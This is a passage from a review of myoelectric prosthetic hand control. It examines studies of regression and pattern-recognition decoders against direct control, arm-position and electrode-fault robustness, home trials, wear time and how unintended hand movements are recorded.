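Hahne, Schweisfurth and colleagues tested a regression decoder with five prosthesis users (*Simultaneous control of multiple functions of bionic hand prostheses*, 2018). The prosthesis had eight electrodes and let users turn the wrist and open the hand at the same time (Brogan, *Self-learning bionic hand could spark ‘new generation’ of prosthetic limbs*, Imperial College London). In tasks resembling daily activities, changing arm position affected control only slightly, and the decoder still worked on a second day without retraining.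 It outperformed two conventional control methods in most conditions.

*Robustness of regression-based myoelectric control in a clinical setting*, an earlier case study by Hahne, Schweisfurth and Farina, shows why such a result needs a comparison. A man with a forearm amputation moved clothespins with his arm low, half raised and raised. Arm position did not affect his times with either the regression decoder or conventional control, so the test may have been too mild to reveal a problem. The evidence on refitting is stronger, because he did just as well on a second day with the first day's decoder.

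*Longitudinal Case Study of Regression-Based Hand Prosthesis Control in Daily Life* (Hahne, Wilke and colleagues, 2020) describes one man who used a regression-controlled prosthesis at home for eight weeks. During the first two weeks, electrodes lifted off his skin and the wrist turned when he did not intend it to. The researchers added a strap to tighten the socket and raised the thresholds by 75%, after which he reported no more false activations. They never retrained the decoder, which they had calibrated with 40 seconds of signal. He had also taken part in the 2018 study, so his results are not fully independent of it.

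These users did much better than the men Vujaklija and colleagues tested, who used a classifier and mostly needed new training data once they put the prosthesis on. Regression may explain part of the difference, but the sockets, tasks and participants also differed. The studies suggest that people using regression compensate well for a new arm position but only partly for refitting. People using a classifier while bearing the full weight of a prosthesis may not be able to compensate enough to use the hand.

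### Calibrating in several positions and adding motion sensors

Geng, Samuel and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the Robustness of Real-Time Myoelectric Pattern Recognition against Arm Position Changes*, tested two ways to reduce the effect of arm position on classifiers, in five men with forearm amputations. The first trained a single decoder on recordings from five arm positions. The second used accelerometers, motion sensors that also respond to gravity and so show how the arm is tilted. The controller identified the arm position, then switched to a decoder calibrated in that position.

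Across all five positions, the men completed 64.6% of the requested movements with a decoder calibrated in one position, 73.3% with the accelerometers, and 77.3% with a decoder trained on all positions. These differences could easily be chance in such a small group (p = 0.52). The test was also lenient, because a movement counted as complete after ten correct decisions out of the roughly 50 possible within the five-second limit.

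Hwang and colleagues found no benefit from calibrating in several positions, perhaps because their participants could already compensate. Geng and colleagues' decoder for all positions had five times as many training examples as their single-position decoder, whereas Hwang and colleagues kept the amount equal, so some of the gain that Geng and colleagues found in amputees may come from having more data. Calibrating in several positions is still sensible for a classifier, because it takes only a few minutes and neither study found that it made live control worse.

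*Evidence that a deep learning regression-based controller mitigates the limb position effect* (Williams, Hebert and colleagues, 2024) is a case study of a woman with a forearm amputation who used a neural network that combined muscle signals with motion-sensor data and produced a continuous output. Calibration took five minutes and included several arm positions. She generally finished tasks faster than with an LDA classifier, though she made more corrections when she had to turn the wrist while holding a clothespin.

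Williams and colleagues found three signs of an arm-position effect with the network, all while the participant moved a pasta box. That task required her to reach across and away from her body, into positions the calibration had not included. They found no signs in the clothespin tasks, which used high positions that the calibration did include. They also compared the three signs with 13 for the LDA classifier, but this comparison is less useful than the link to missing calibration positions because the 13 came from an earlier study of people without amputations.

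Motion sensors can also make a decoder look better on recordings than it would be in use. *QA-CMIF* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) used existing recordings of nine people with forearm amputations attempting 17 movements. A network given data from one accelerometer and no muscle signals identified 58.7% of the windows correctly, when guessing would give about 6%. With 12 accelerometers, accuracy reached 89.9% in six of these people. In prompted recordings, each hand movement may come with a characteristic arm movement. At home, a wearer may reach towards the same shelf to pick up a jar or to put one down, and the arm's motion cannot show whether the hand should close or open.

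### Detecting a failed electrode

A single bad electrode can mislead a network that mixes all the signals in its first step. Tao and colleagues' network first processes each of 12 electrode signals separately and gives each one a reliability score between 0 and 1. The score depends partly on four simple measures: the signal's size, its range, how quickly it changes, and the share of readings that are exactly zero. The network then estimates what an unreliable electrode should have contributed, using the other electrodes and one accelerometer on the forearm:

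repaired features = r × measured features + g × (1 − r) × estimated features

Here r is the reliability score and g is a factor learned in training, about 0.6 for this group. The network keeps the measured features almost unchanged when r is close to 1 and relies on the estimate when r is close to 0.

The table gives the accuracy for the nine people with amputations when all 12 electrodes worked and when the researchers simulated loss of skin contact at six of them.

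| Network | All electrodes working | Six electrodes faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 65.6% | 32.0% |
| Same network, trained with simulated faults | 68.1% | 59.3% |
| Separate processing and reliability scores | 74.9% | 68.5% |
| Separate processing, scores and repair | 74.9% | 70.0% |
| Accelerometer only | 58.7% | 58.7% |

Training on examples of faults improved accuracy the most. Processing the electrodes separately and scoring them added another nine points when electrodes failed. Repairing the faulty signals added only 1.6 points, although it helped all nine people. Even two faulty electrodes reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 33.2%.

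The simulated faults were probably easier to detect than real ones. Tao and colleagues trained and tested the network on faults generated by the same formulas, and a simulated broken wire produced exact zeros, which one of the four measures detects directly. A real broken wire may pick up noise instead. They also left rest out of the recordings, so the results cannot show whether a faulty electrode would open a hand that should keep still. Nobody controlled a hand with the network, so it is unknown how much a wearer could have corrected.

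When nearly all the electrodes fail, the network relies mostly on the accelerometer and still outputs a movement. A prosthesis should not act on that output. The controller would be safer if it stopped accepting muscle commands and alerted the wearer once too many reliability scores were low. The wearer would then need another way to open the hand.

### What to test before fitting

A test before the wearer takes the prosthesis home should use the complete prosthesis and the wearer's own socket, because sockets accounted for most of the unwanted movements that Chadwell and colleagues counted. The test should also be closed-loop, because testing on recordings can exaggerate problems that a wearer easily corrects.

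| Disturbance | Test |
|---|---|
| Arm position | Use the hand overhead, near the floor and across the body, including positions left out of calibration |
| Load | Hold light and heavy objects with the arm stretched out |
| Refitting | Take the prosthesis off, put it back on and test at once without recalibrating, then repeat on another day |
| Sweat and fatigue | Repeat the tasks after exercise and after several hours of wear |
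| Transitions | Change directly between each pair of movements, slowly and quickly |
| Electrode fault | Disconnect each electrode in turn, with the hand at rest and while it grips an unbreakable object |

Each test should include periods when the wearer moves the arm but wants the hand to stay still. The tester should count false activations, wrong movements and missed commands separately, and report the worst condition as well as the average. The tester should also report the first minute after refitting separately, because the performance of Hwang and colleagues' participants partly recovered after one run, and a longer average would hide the initial drop.

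A short test can reveal common failures without ruling out rare ones. If the hand never opens by mistake in 60 arm movements, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who raises the arm 200 times a day would have about ten unwanted openings daily. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 movements without a failure.

### When the decoder keeps learning

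A decoder that adapts during use could adjust to a shifted electrode or a tired muscle without a new calibration session. In the clothespin case study, Hahne and colleagues adapted the decoder while the man steered a cursor to targets in a computer game. The controller had each target's position, so it could compare his muscle signals with the movement he was trying to make. The *Symposium Proceedings* of the Myoelectric Controls and Upper Limb Prosthetics Symposium (2024) include papers on incremental learning and self-calibrating control.

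In daily life there are no on-screen targets to show what the wearer intended, so the classifier has to infer it. If it treats its own decisions as correct, updating on its mistakes can make it less accurate. Suppose it separates "close" from "open" by a single feature, which averages 4 for "close" and 8 for "open", with the boundary halfway between them at 6. Then the socket shifts, and the wearer's attempts to close the hand produce values of 6.5. The classifier labels them "open" and moves its average for "open" a tenth of the way towards each new example. After ten mistakes, which take a quarter of a second at 40 decisions a second, that average has fallen to about 7 and the boundary to 5.5. A "close" contraction with a value of 5.7, which the classifier would previously have recognised, now opens the hand.

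Learning only from confident decisions does not reliably prevent this, because LDA can assign high confidence to a wrong decision. The controller could treat a quick reversal by the wearer as a sign of an error, but wearers also reverse quickly when they put down one object and pick up another. Wearers also learn as they use the hand. If a wearer has started contracting harder to make up for a weak electrode, and the decoder then adjusts for the same electrode, the hand will move too fast.

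If the decoder keeps learning during use, it is no longer the one that passed the test before fitting. A designer can limit how far each decision boundary may move and check every update against stored recordings with known labels. This check can reveal whether the updated decoder has started to confuse "open" with "close", but not whether it suits the new socket position. The wearer also needs a way to restore the earlier decoder without using a muscle command.

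## Home trials of learned control against conventional control

Tests before fitting last a few hours or days, so they can't show how a learned decoder performs over years of sweat, fatigue and refitting the socket. A home trial can show some of these effects. It can also compare the decoder with the controller the person would otherwise use, which helps anyone choosing a prosthesis because direct control makes errors too.

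### Six weeks at home with each method

*Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees* (Hargrove, Miller and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods in men with above-elbow amputations. All had undergone targeted muscle reinnervation, in which a surgeon connects nerves that once served the hand to spare muscle in the upper arm. When one of these men tries to close his missing hand, part of his biceps contracts, and electrodes on the skin can record its electrical signal.

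Eight men completed the trial, and a ninth withdrew because of unrelated back pain. Each had a prosthesis with a powered elbow, a powered wrist and a gripping device. Seven chose a motorised hook and one chose a hand, so the results mostly concern hooks.

With direct control, one pair of muscle sites typically moved the elbow and another opened and closed the hook. The men could move both at once but had to switch modes to turn the wrist. Pattern recognition let them move all three without switching modes, but only one at a time. The prosthetist drew numbers from a container to decide which four men started with direct control and which four with pattern recognition. The men had three or four days of therapy, about eight hours a day, and used each method at home for at least six weeks.

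At the end of the home period, participants took an average of 90 seconds to move three clothespins from a horizontal bar to a vertical one with pattern recognition and 137 seconds with direct control, a significant difference (p = 0.024). They also scored significantly better on SHAP with pattern recognition (p = 0.041). SHAP scores rose during the home period with pattern recognition but stayed the same with direct control, so a test straight after training would have missed much of the benefit.

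In the Box and Block Test, the men moved slightly fewer blocks with pattern recognition, 13.4 against 15.6, but the difference was not significant. Hargrove and colleagues had a good explanation for why the other two tests differed. Clothespins and SHAP tasks require the wrist, and direct control takes extra time whenever the man has to switch to it. Moving blocks requires only the elbow and the hook, so the men never had to switch.

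They also used the Assessment of Capacity for Myoelectric Control (ACMC), in which an observer scores how well a person controls the prosthesis during untimed everyday tasks. The average was 47.3 with pattern recognition and 44.4 with direct control, again not a significant difference. But each man's two scores differed by more than 2.5 points, the smallest change the test can reliably detect. Six men did better with pattern recognition and two with direct control, so the choice of method can make a noticeable difference for an individual in either direction.

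Seven of the eight men preferred pattern recognition, mainly because they did not have to switch. The eighth did worse with it on every outcome measure. Participants noticed unintended movements with both methods. With pattern recognition, the prosthesis sometimes moved when they did not want it to. They sometimes found it hard to move one joint without the other under direct control, because both joints were always active. Hargrove and colleagues did not report how often either problem occurred, so it is unclear from this trial which method was safer.

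### Wear time and recalibration

The controller recorded how long each man had the prosthesis switched on. The average was 148 hours with pattern recognition and 139 with direct control, and the difference was not significant. Without one man, who logged 367 hours with pattern recognition and 255 with direct control, the average would have been lower with pattern recognition. Five of the eight men wore the prosthesis less with pattern recognition. One of these five used it for 15 hours with pattern recognition and 41 with direct control, but he preferred pattern recognition.

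The men recalibrated the decoder 33 times on average, with individual totals from 7 to 73. The man who preferred direct control recalibrated once every 1.4 hours of wear, while the others averaged once every 1.9 to 8.5 hours. This is only one case, but a clinician could reasonably treat frequent recalibration as a sign that a decoder does not suit its user.

The men could recalibrate pattern recognition at home whenever they liked but could not adjust their direct control settings. This may have favoured pattern recognition, although home recalibration is also a real advantage of pattern recognition systems.

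The trial has other weaknesses. Everyone knew which control method was in use. The researchers registered the trial in March 2017, more than a year after it ended. Hargrove and Kuiken had a financial interest in Coapt, a company that sells pattern recognition controllers, although the trial used none of its products. The paper lists a fourth main outcome, the Jebsen-Taylor hand function test, but gives no results for it. With four main outcomes, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither significant result meets that standard.

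The advantage on the clothespin task is still believable because it is large and avoiding the switch should help in that task. The word "outperforms" in the paper's title is fair for tasks that use all three joints, but the trial doesn't support it for simpler ones.

### What the clinical tests can show about safety

These tests measure how well a person can do things with a prosthesis. An accidental opening affects the score only indirectly.

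| Test | What the person does | What the score reflects | Likely effect of one accidental opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and Block Test | Moves blocks over a partition for one minute | Number of blocks | One block fewer |
| Clothespin task | Moves clothespins between two bars | Speed | A few seconds lost |
| SHAP | Completes 26 tasks with various objects | Mostly speed | A few seconds lost |
| Jebsen-Taylor test | Completes seven tasks, such as turning pages and moving cans | Speed | A few seconds lost |
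| ACMC | Does everyday tasks while an observer watches | Quality of control | A lower rating, if the observer notices |
| Activities Measure for Upper Limb Amputees (AM-ULA) | Does 18 everyday tasks | Completion, speed, skill, quality of movement and independence | A lower rating for that task |

A wearer who takes four seconds per block and never drops one scores 15 in a minute. If another wearer takes 3.3 seconds per attempt and makes 18 attempts, but the hand opens too early in three of them, that wearer also scores 15 despite dropping one block in six.

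Most of these tests also keep the hand opening and closing, so they include little time when it should only maintain its grip. The coffee cup in the opening section fell while the wearer was leaning on a door, and none of the tests in the table is designed to reproduce that situation.

Home trials allow far more time for failures to appear, but not enough to rule out rare accidents. The eight men used pattern recognition for about 1,180 hours. If the researchers had counted dangerous openings and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as about one every 390 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who wears a prosthesis eight hours a day would have about seven dangerous openings a year.

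### A hand with several grips

People with below-elbow amputations don't have a prosthetic elbow to control, but their prosthetic hand may have many grips. Simon, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *User Performance With a Transradial Multi-Articulating Hand Prosthesis*, compared learned and conventional control in this group using the i-limb, a commercial hand with separately moving fingers. Participants used each method at home for eight weeks, in random order. The study had eleven participants, according to The O&P EDGE's *Study Tests In-home Pattern Recognition Prosthetic Control* (2022).

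In *Results of Targeted Muscle Reinnervation in Individuals with a Transradial Amputation*, Turner, Simon and colleagues report that wearers using direct control changed grip with a trigger, such as co-contraction or three quick muscle pulses, while wearers using pattern recognition attempted the new grip. With both methods, the hand had to open fully before it could change grip. This rule limits the harm from some decoder errors. If the decoder confuses two grips while the wearer is holding a jar, the fingers do not rearrange themselves around it, although a false "open" can still make the hand drop the jar.

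Simon and colleagues found that participants had significantly better ACMC scores with pattern recognition than with direct control after the home period, but found no difference in the other outcome measures. Participants also used a broader range of grips at home with pattern recognition, although it gave them fewer to choose from. Turner and colleagues report an average of 3.63 available grips with pattern recognition and 4.75 with direct control, because therapists set up only the grips that each person could control reliably. A manufacturer's count of available grips is therefore a poor guide to how many a wearer will use.

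The controller also saved the muscle signals from calibrations at home. On these recordings, the decoder's offline accuracy averaged 81.5% across three to five grips. Some researchers consider 90% the minimum for a usable decoder, yet participants controlled the hand with this one at least as well as they did with direct control. The O&P EDGE reports that some calibrations contained signal noise or badly timed contractions. A prosthesis could check for both as soon as the wearer finishes calibrating and prompt the wearer to repeat the calibration if needed.

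Turner and colleagues give average scores for eight people who used both methods, then had their forearm nerves rerouted and completed another eight-week home trial with pattern recognition. The post-surgery averages cover only seven people because the pandemic delayed the eighth person's tests.

| Test | Direct control, before surgery | Pattern recognition, before surgery | Pattern recognition, after surgery |
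|---|---|---|---|
| Box and Block Test (blocks) | 17.4 | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| SHAP (higher is better) | 36.6 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| AM-ULA (higher is better) | 19.7 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| Jebsen-Taylor test (seconds) | 265 | 226 | 185 |

Before surgery, the two methods did not differ significantly on any measure. Pattern recognition after surgery was significantly better than direct control before surgery on the AM-ULA and the Jebsen-Taylor test. But everyone completed the home trial after surgery last, with months of extra experience, and nobody tried direct control again for comparison. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain the improvement.

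The scores may also understate what the hand could do. During the tests, some participants kept the same grip for every task because switching was difficult or not worth the effort. A person who picks up a jar with a fine pinch will get a poor score even if the decoder makes no mistakes.

The Chicago rehabilitation hospital that conducted both the above-elbow trial and the i-limb research has a licensing agreement with Coapt, whose controller the i-limb participants used. Kuiken and Hargrove also own part of the company. These financial ties make trials by other groups more valuable, though they are no reason to dismiss the results.

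### Less favourable results

Researchers without that connection have reported worse results. Resnik, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of EMG pattern recognition for upper limb prosthesis control*, recruited four people with below-elbow amputations to compare the two methods. Two withdrew during pattern recognition training. A third completed only the pattern recognition half because of an unrelated injury. The remaining participant, a 27-year-old woman, used both methods on a prosthesis with a powered gripper and a rotating wrist.

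Immediately after training, she moved 17 blocks in a minute with direct control and 7 with pattern recognition. She moved 11 clothespins with direct control and 6 with pattern recognition. About a quarter of the measures favoured direct control, and the rest showed similar results for both methods. A week later, the gap in blocks had narrowed to six (21 against 15), which is within the test's margin of error.

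She already used direct control every day to open and close her own prosthesis, which gave her some advantages with it, and she never took the experimental prosthesis home. In the above-elbow trial, SHAP scores with pattern recognition improved only during home use, so her laboratory test may have come too early. *Assessing Functional Changes With the Integration of Wrist Flexion*, a 2026 study of a powered wrist, raises the same concern. It used test results from before the home period because pandemic restrictions had kept some participants from completing that period.

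Resnik and colleagues suggest that the number of powered joints matters more. With two joints, the wearer of a directly controlled prosthesis only has to switch between one and the other, so pattern recognition has little to improve. They expect pattern recognition to help more when there are at least three. A 2016 home trial by Kuiken and colleagues is consistent with this. Its three participants used prostheses with three powered functions and did better with pattern recognition than with direct control on several tasks that required bending the wrist, but only after using the prosthesis at home.

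However, pattern recognition does not always have the advantage when a prosthesis has more joints. Resnik, Acluche and colleagues (2018) studied a motorised arm with a powered wrist and six grips in *EMG pattern recognition compared to foot control of the DEKA Arm*. One group controlled the arm through pattern recognition, using a Coapt system adapted for it. The other group wore motion sensors on their shoes and controlled the arm mainly by tilting their feet.

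Nine people with below-elbow amputations used pattern recognition and 17 used foot control. After training, the pattern recognition group moved one light can every ten seconds and the foot control group moved one every three seconds, although the pattern recognition group had trained for longer (an average of 22 hours against 14). After a period of home use, the five remaining pattern recognition users were still slower and were less satisfied with the prosthesis. They reported using the arm for none of the everyday activities on a standard questionnaire, while the ten foot control users were using it for more activities than they had with their own prostheses.

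Resnik and colleagues called clinical use of pattern recognition with this arm "premature". Their study was not randomized. Early participants received foot control, and later ones received pattern recognition once the researchers had funding for it. Pattern recognition also ran on two prototypes with repeated technical faults. The results are therefore strong evidence against those prototypes but much weaker evidence against pattern recognition in general. However, foot control does not work while the wearer is walking and is unsuitable for people with poor balance or serious leg impairments.

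Still, pattern recognition might plausibly struggle with a more capable arm, because every added movement saves the wearer a switch but gives the decoder another pattern to confuse. The prosthesis in the case study had four movements plus rest, so the decoder could confuse ten pairs of patterns. The above-elbow trial had six movements plus rest, or 21 pairs. The second DEKA prototype allowed up to 12 movements plus rest, or 78 pairs. Pattern recognition may therefore help most with a moderate number of movements, where switching is already a nuisance but the patterns are still distinct.

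### What users and therapists said

Interviews can reveal errors that a function test does not record. *User experience of controlling the DEKA Arm with EMG pattern recognition* reports interviews with twelve people who tried this control method. One man said that in certain arm positions "you want to close and it opens up and you drop your utensil". Another said he accidentally opened the hand or bent the wrist when concentrating on something else.

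Some of these errors led to more errors. After a couple of hours, one man found that the arm no longer did what he wanted, so he contracted his muscles harder, which tired them further. Another sweated so much that the arm kept overshooting. Recalibration usually helped, but one user sometimes had to do it six or seven times in a row. Participants also found calibration tiring, partly because the heavy arm swung around as it demonstrated the movements.

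At the end of the home period, four of six people who already had a prosthesis preferred their own controls, and the other two had no preference. They often complained about the hardware. The arm needed 3.9 repairs per person on average during home use, and ten of the eleven people who finished laboratory training criticised its weight or bulk. Several still liked pattern recognition. One man said it learned from him, whereas with conventional control he had to do the learning. He thought it would work very well with a simpler hand.

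Franzke and colleagues heard similar complaints from four users who had tried the experimental system. The therapist who had trained them shared their doubts about its robustness. Changes in temperature, humidity and socket position made it unreliable. The users also found the training long and exhausting. They had spread their experience with the system over one to two years, which is a poor way to learn any skill, so regular use might have improved their opinion.

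Opinions on conventional control were also divided, with seven of the 15 users satisfied, five dissatisfied and three giving mixed answers. Whatever the control method, most used the prosthetic hand to hold objects still while the other hand did the work, for instance when opening a jar or cutting food. For someone who uses the hand mainly as a clamp, a slow change of grip matters little and a false "open" is the most serious error, so a decoder that switches grips quickly but sometimes lets go would be worse than a slower one that holds reliably.

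### The case for simpler control

People who prefer direct control value its predictability. DEKA Arm users described direct control as simple and said that it "will work no matter what". It did not need recalibrating, and they already knew which muscle controlled which movement. One man who had lost both legs as well as his hand left the DEKA Arm at home and wore his own gripper because it was faster and easier. Another user stopped using the arm soon after an upgrade gave him two more movements to control.

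Direct control with switching also has a safety advantage. While the controller is in hand mode, no muscle signal can turn the wrist unless the wearer first triggers a switch, a step that users find very annoying. Pattern recognition doesn't require this step, so any movement on the decoder's list can happen at any time. The protection from switching is only partial, because the hand can still open by mistake and an accidental co-contraction can put the controller into the wrong mode.

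Some people choose a body-powered prosthesis, which has no electrodes or motors. A harness and cable connect the shoulders to a hook or hand, and a shoulder movement opens or closes it. Sweat cannot disturb the cable's signal, and there is no decoder to misread it. Stretching the shoulder at the wrong moment could still pull the cable, but the wearer would feel the pull.

That feeling is central to the case for body power. The cable passes position, and in some cases force, back to the wearer, who can sense what the hook is doing without looking. Engdahl, Gonzalez and colleagues summarise their tests of this idea with nine prosthesis users in *Perspectives on the comparative benefits of body-powered and myoelectric upper limb prostheses* (2024). When participants had to judge the stiffness of a virtual object from force alone, those with body-powered devices did better than those with muscle-controlled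 devices, who performed close to chance.

This advantage was not consistent across other tasks. People typically handled objects more slowly and less smoothly with muscle-controlled devices, but not in every task. Neither muscle control nor body power was consistently better for accurate reaching or for making the prosthesis feel like part of the body. Two earlier reviews, covering 27 experimental studies published up to 2016, also found no general advantage for either. All of Engdahl and colleagues' participants who used muscle signals had direct control, so these tests do not show how body power compares with a learned decoder.

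Cost is another argument for simpler devices in the United States, where some insurers treat body-powered prostheses as the standard of care. They cover muscle-controlled ones only if a body-powered one cannot meet the patient's needs, because they think the more advanced technology should be used only when it offers something more. Engdahl and colleagues object that there is too little evidence to rank the devices this way and that doing so denies some devices to people who cannot pay for them. They want prescriptions to depend on individual needs and preferences. The above-elbow trial supports this view, since its participants differed in which method suited them.

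### Why people stop wearing a prosthesis

Estimates of how many people give up their prostheses vary widely. *Approaches for retraining sEMG classifiers for upper-limb prostheses* puts abandonment at up to 44% in 2020. Franzke and colleagues cite rejection rates of up to 23% for muscle-controlled hands, which they link to dissatisfaction. In their case study, Resnik and colleagues report that 10% to 25% of people with upper-limb amputations use no prosthesis at all. These figures measure different things. For example, someone who replaces an electric hand with a hook has rejected the hand but still uses a prosthesis.

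The reasons people stop using prostheses are also disputed. The paper on retraining lists weight, lack of sensory feedback and functional limitations, including unexpected movements. If unexpected movements make people stop, better decoders should help more of them continue. But when the men in the above-elbow trial explained why they had not worn the prosthesis, they mentioned its weight, its battery life, hot weather, shoulder pain and sunburn, and none explicitly blamed poor control. Several of the users whom Franzke and colleagues interviewed avoided difficult tasks for fear of breaking the hand, and one put the cost of a repair at 2,000 euros. Engdahl and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of people who did not use a prosthesis gave cost as a major reason.

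The two explanations are easier to reconcile if wearers weigh the benefits of a prosthesis against its burdens. One DEKA Arm user complained that the arm did not work well enough to justify the battery, belt and cord. Better control might have made the arm's weight worth carrying. The men in the above-elbow trial were also experienced users of muscle-controlled prostheses who had volunteered for months of testing. People who had given up using a prosthesis because of poor control were probably less likely to take part.

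Home trials can also overstate daily wear, because researchers often ask people to wear the device. In *Myoelectric prosthesis hand grasp control following targeted muscle reinnervation*, Simon, Turner and colleagues (2023) followed people using the i-limb with pattern recognition before and after surgery. Participants had to wear the hand for an average of at least two hours a day in the first two home trials, but could wear it as much or as little as they liked in the last.

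| Home trial | Average length | Days with the hand switched on | Total hours | Hours per day of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery, minimum wear required | 70 days | 51 | 265 | 3.8 |
| After surgery, minimum wear required | 73 days | 43 | 211 | 2.9 |
| After surgery, no minimum | 119 days | 21 | 68 | 0.6 |

Without the requirement, average wear fell to 34 minutes a day, even though participants could use the hand better than before surgery. After this last period, they scored 12.6 points higher on SHAP and moved 5.8 more blocks. Pattern recognition may not have caused the low wear, because the researchers did not offer direct control under the same conditions. Participants also had their own prostheses, some of which may have suited their work better, and the study hand had no powered wrist.

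The averages leave out three of the eleven participants, who withdrew, including one who could not manage two hours of wear a day. These withdrawals are as relevant to someone deciding whether to buy such a hand as the scores of those who stayed.

*The implementation of artificial intelligence in upper extremity surgery*, a review, lists a study in which one person with an above-elbow amputation used pattern recognition for a year, and both use and function improved. Coapt has completed a trial focused on wear time, which compared a decoder that allows several movements at once with one that allows only one at a time, for eight weeks each. Hours of wear show better than test scores whether people find a prosthesis worth having. They are less useful for judging safety, because a wearer who has learned not to trust the hand with a hot drink may still keep it on all day.

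## How errors are recorded once the hand is in daily use

Home trials show how long people wear a prosthesis and how well they score in tests, but rarely how often the hand does something the wearer did not intend. In *An Alternative Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Approach for the Control of Hand Prostheses*, Mastinu, Ahlberg and colleagues (2018) tried to count these errors by putting buttons on a prosthesis so that the wearer could report each error as it happened.

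The wearer was a man born without a hand, who had used conventional muscle-controlled prostheses for about 20 years. The researchers, most of them at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gave him an i-limb hand with six electrode channels and an LDA classifier that chose between opening, closing, three grips and rest. The classifier made a decision every 50 milliseconds. The hand carried out "open" and "close" immediately but changed grip only after a vote over 11 decisions, which took 0.55 seconds. The i-limb takes a couple of seconds to change grip, so a single wrong decision there would have delayed him much longer than a brief twitch.

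### Five days with error buttons

When the hand made a wrong movement, the man pressed an error button on the outside of the socket. The controller paused until he indicated which movement he had wanted, then stored the error with that label. He could not enter which wrong movement the hand had made, so the researchers inferred it from the controller's decisions in the three seconds before each report, choosing the most common one that differed from the movement he said he had wanted.

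The participant used the system for five days, averaging about seven hours a day, and retrained the decoder every morning in three arm positions. On the last two days he used it for only about four and a half hours. The socket was too tight and pressed on a nerve at his elbow, and he had to stop when the numbness turned into pain.

The hand's most common error was to point a finger when the user wanted to open it. Less often, it formed a fine pinch when he wanted to close it. Both errors make anatomical sense, because pointing uses muscles that also open the hand, and pinching uses muscles that also close it. He noticed that many errors happened while he was moving his arm or holding it in an unusual position.

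Mastinu and colleagues describe the errors as relatively infrequent, and the number the user reported per hour tended to fall over the five days. They attribute the fall to practice. He may also have grown tired of pressing buttons to report errors, which would lower the count without any improvement in the hand. Mastinu and colleagues give no overall accuracy figure for the five days, calling such a figure "basically meaningless" because most of the classifier's decisions were rest.

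Two weeks later, the man assembled a lamp, wrapped a present and set a table, once with pattern recognition and once with direct control. An occupational therapist scored videos of him on the ACMC without knowing which method he was using. Direct control scored higher overall, mainly for better timing, although pattern recognition scored higher on the last activity. He did each activity with pattern recognition first, so he was more familiar with the activity when he repeated it with direct control.

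One user found choosing a grip more natural with pattern recognition, but he distrusted its "open" and "close" commands and watched the hand more closely when using them. Errors that researchers would consider infrequent can evidently still change how someone uses a hand.

### Errors the buttons could not record

The most serious gap in the log is that it could not correctly record false activations. Because of hardware limits, the man could not enter "rest" as the intended movement, so he could not report that the hand had moved when he wanted it to keep still. Mastinu and colleagues ask whether a hand that drops hot coffee once in 100 times could be called trustworthy, but their log had no correct label for such a drop.

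Wearers also needed a free hand and a free moment to press the buttons. Someone who has just spilled coffee will probably clean it up before reporting the error. The analysis counted every movement without an error report as correct, so each unreported error lowered the measured error rate. If the hand makes 1,000 movements, 50 of them wrong, and the wearer reports 30, the recorded error rate is 3% instead of 5%.

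Mastinu and colleagues checked their labels with a statistical model. It separated the movements clearly among decisions labelled correct and much less clearly among those labelled wrong, which supports the man's reports of errors. The model is less useful for finding errors he didn't report, because if a knocked electrode produces a signal that looks like a clear "open" contraction, the resulting error looks like a correct decision.

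### Controller logs, wrist sensors and clinic tests

Other records require less effort from the wearer, but they contain even less information about what the wearer wanted.

| Source | What it records | What it shows about intention |
|---|---|---|
| Error buttons | Errors the wearer notices and reports | The wearer's own account, given afterwards |
| Controller log | Decisions, signal features, hours switched on, recalibrations | Nothing, except during calibration |
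| Wrist sensors | Arm movement and approximate wear time | Nothing |
| Test of unwanted activations | Hand movements while the person tries to keep the hand still | The tester's instruction, for a few minutes |

The Chalmers controller made 20 decisions a second, or about half a million in a seven-hour day. A log of these decisions can show that the hand opened at 10:42, and a motor current reading could show that it was holding something at the time, but neither would show whether the wearer put down a cup or dropped it. The number of recalibrations is also ambiguous, because one wearer may recalibrate after every error and another every morning out of habit.

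Unlike recordings from daily use, calibration recordings show which movement the wearer was trying to make, because the wearer follows prompts. A clinician could check them for a loose electrode or a late contraction without seeing the wearer. The programme of the 2020 Myoelectric Controls and Upper Limb Prosthetics Symposium (MEC20) lists a paper on using calibration recordings as a remote diagnostic tool. However, these recordings only show how the wearer contracts on request, not what happened during an error in daily use, such as a dropped cup.

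Wrist sensors are meant to replace the wearer's memory, since self-reported use is prone to errors of recall and bias, as Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues (2018) note in *Corrigendum*. For their 2021 study, Chadwell and colleagues had all 20 participants wear a motion sensor on each wrist for a week. They added up the movement in every minute and calculated

reliance on the natural arm = natural arm movement / (natural arm movement + prosthetic arm movement)

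*Upper limb activity in myoelectric prosthesis users* (2018) used sensors on both arms to record a week of daily activity. The intact arm's median share of that activity was 80%, where equal use would give 50%. People wore the prosthesis for between 3 and 107 hours that week, with a median of 46. The sensors measure the movement of the arm rather than the fingers, so they do not record a hand opening by itself while the arm is still. They also cannot distinguish gripping an object from steadying it, so the paper recommends adding a log of hand activations.

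Wear time cannot serve as a proxy for reliability either. In the 2021 study, people whose own sockets caused more unwanted closing tended to wear the prosthesis more. This may be chance, but there was little sign that they wore it less.

The arm-raising test described earlier comes closest to showing what the person intended, because the tester has asked them to keep the hand still. Four of the 20 participants had no unwanted activations in 48 arm movements, while one had 16. Even with an instruction, the cause of an error can be unclear. Chadwell and colleagues asked participants to open or close the hand at a light signal, but could not tell whether a wrong response came from the person or the prosthesis. Two participants said the hand did the opposite of what they intended while they watched the light, but moved as intended when they looked at the hand.

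### Recalibration without a clinician

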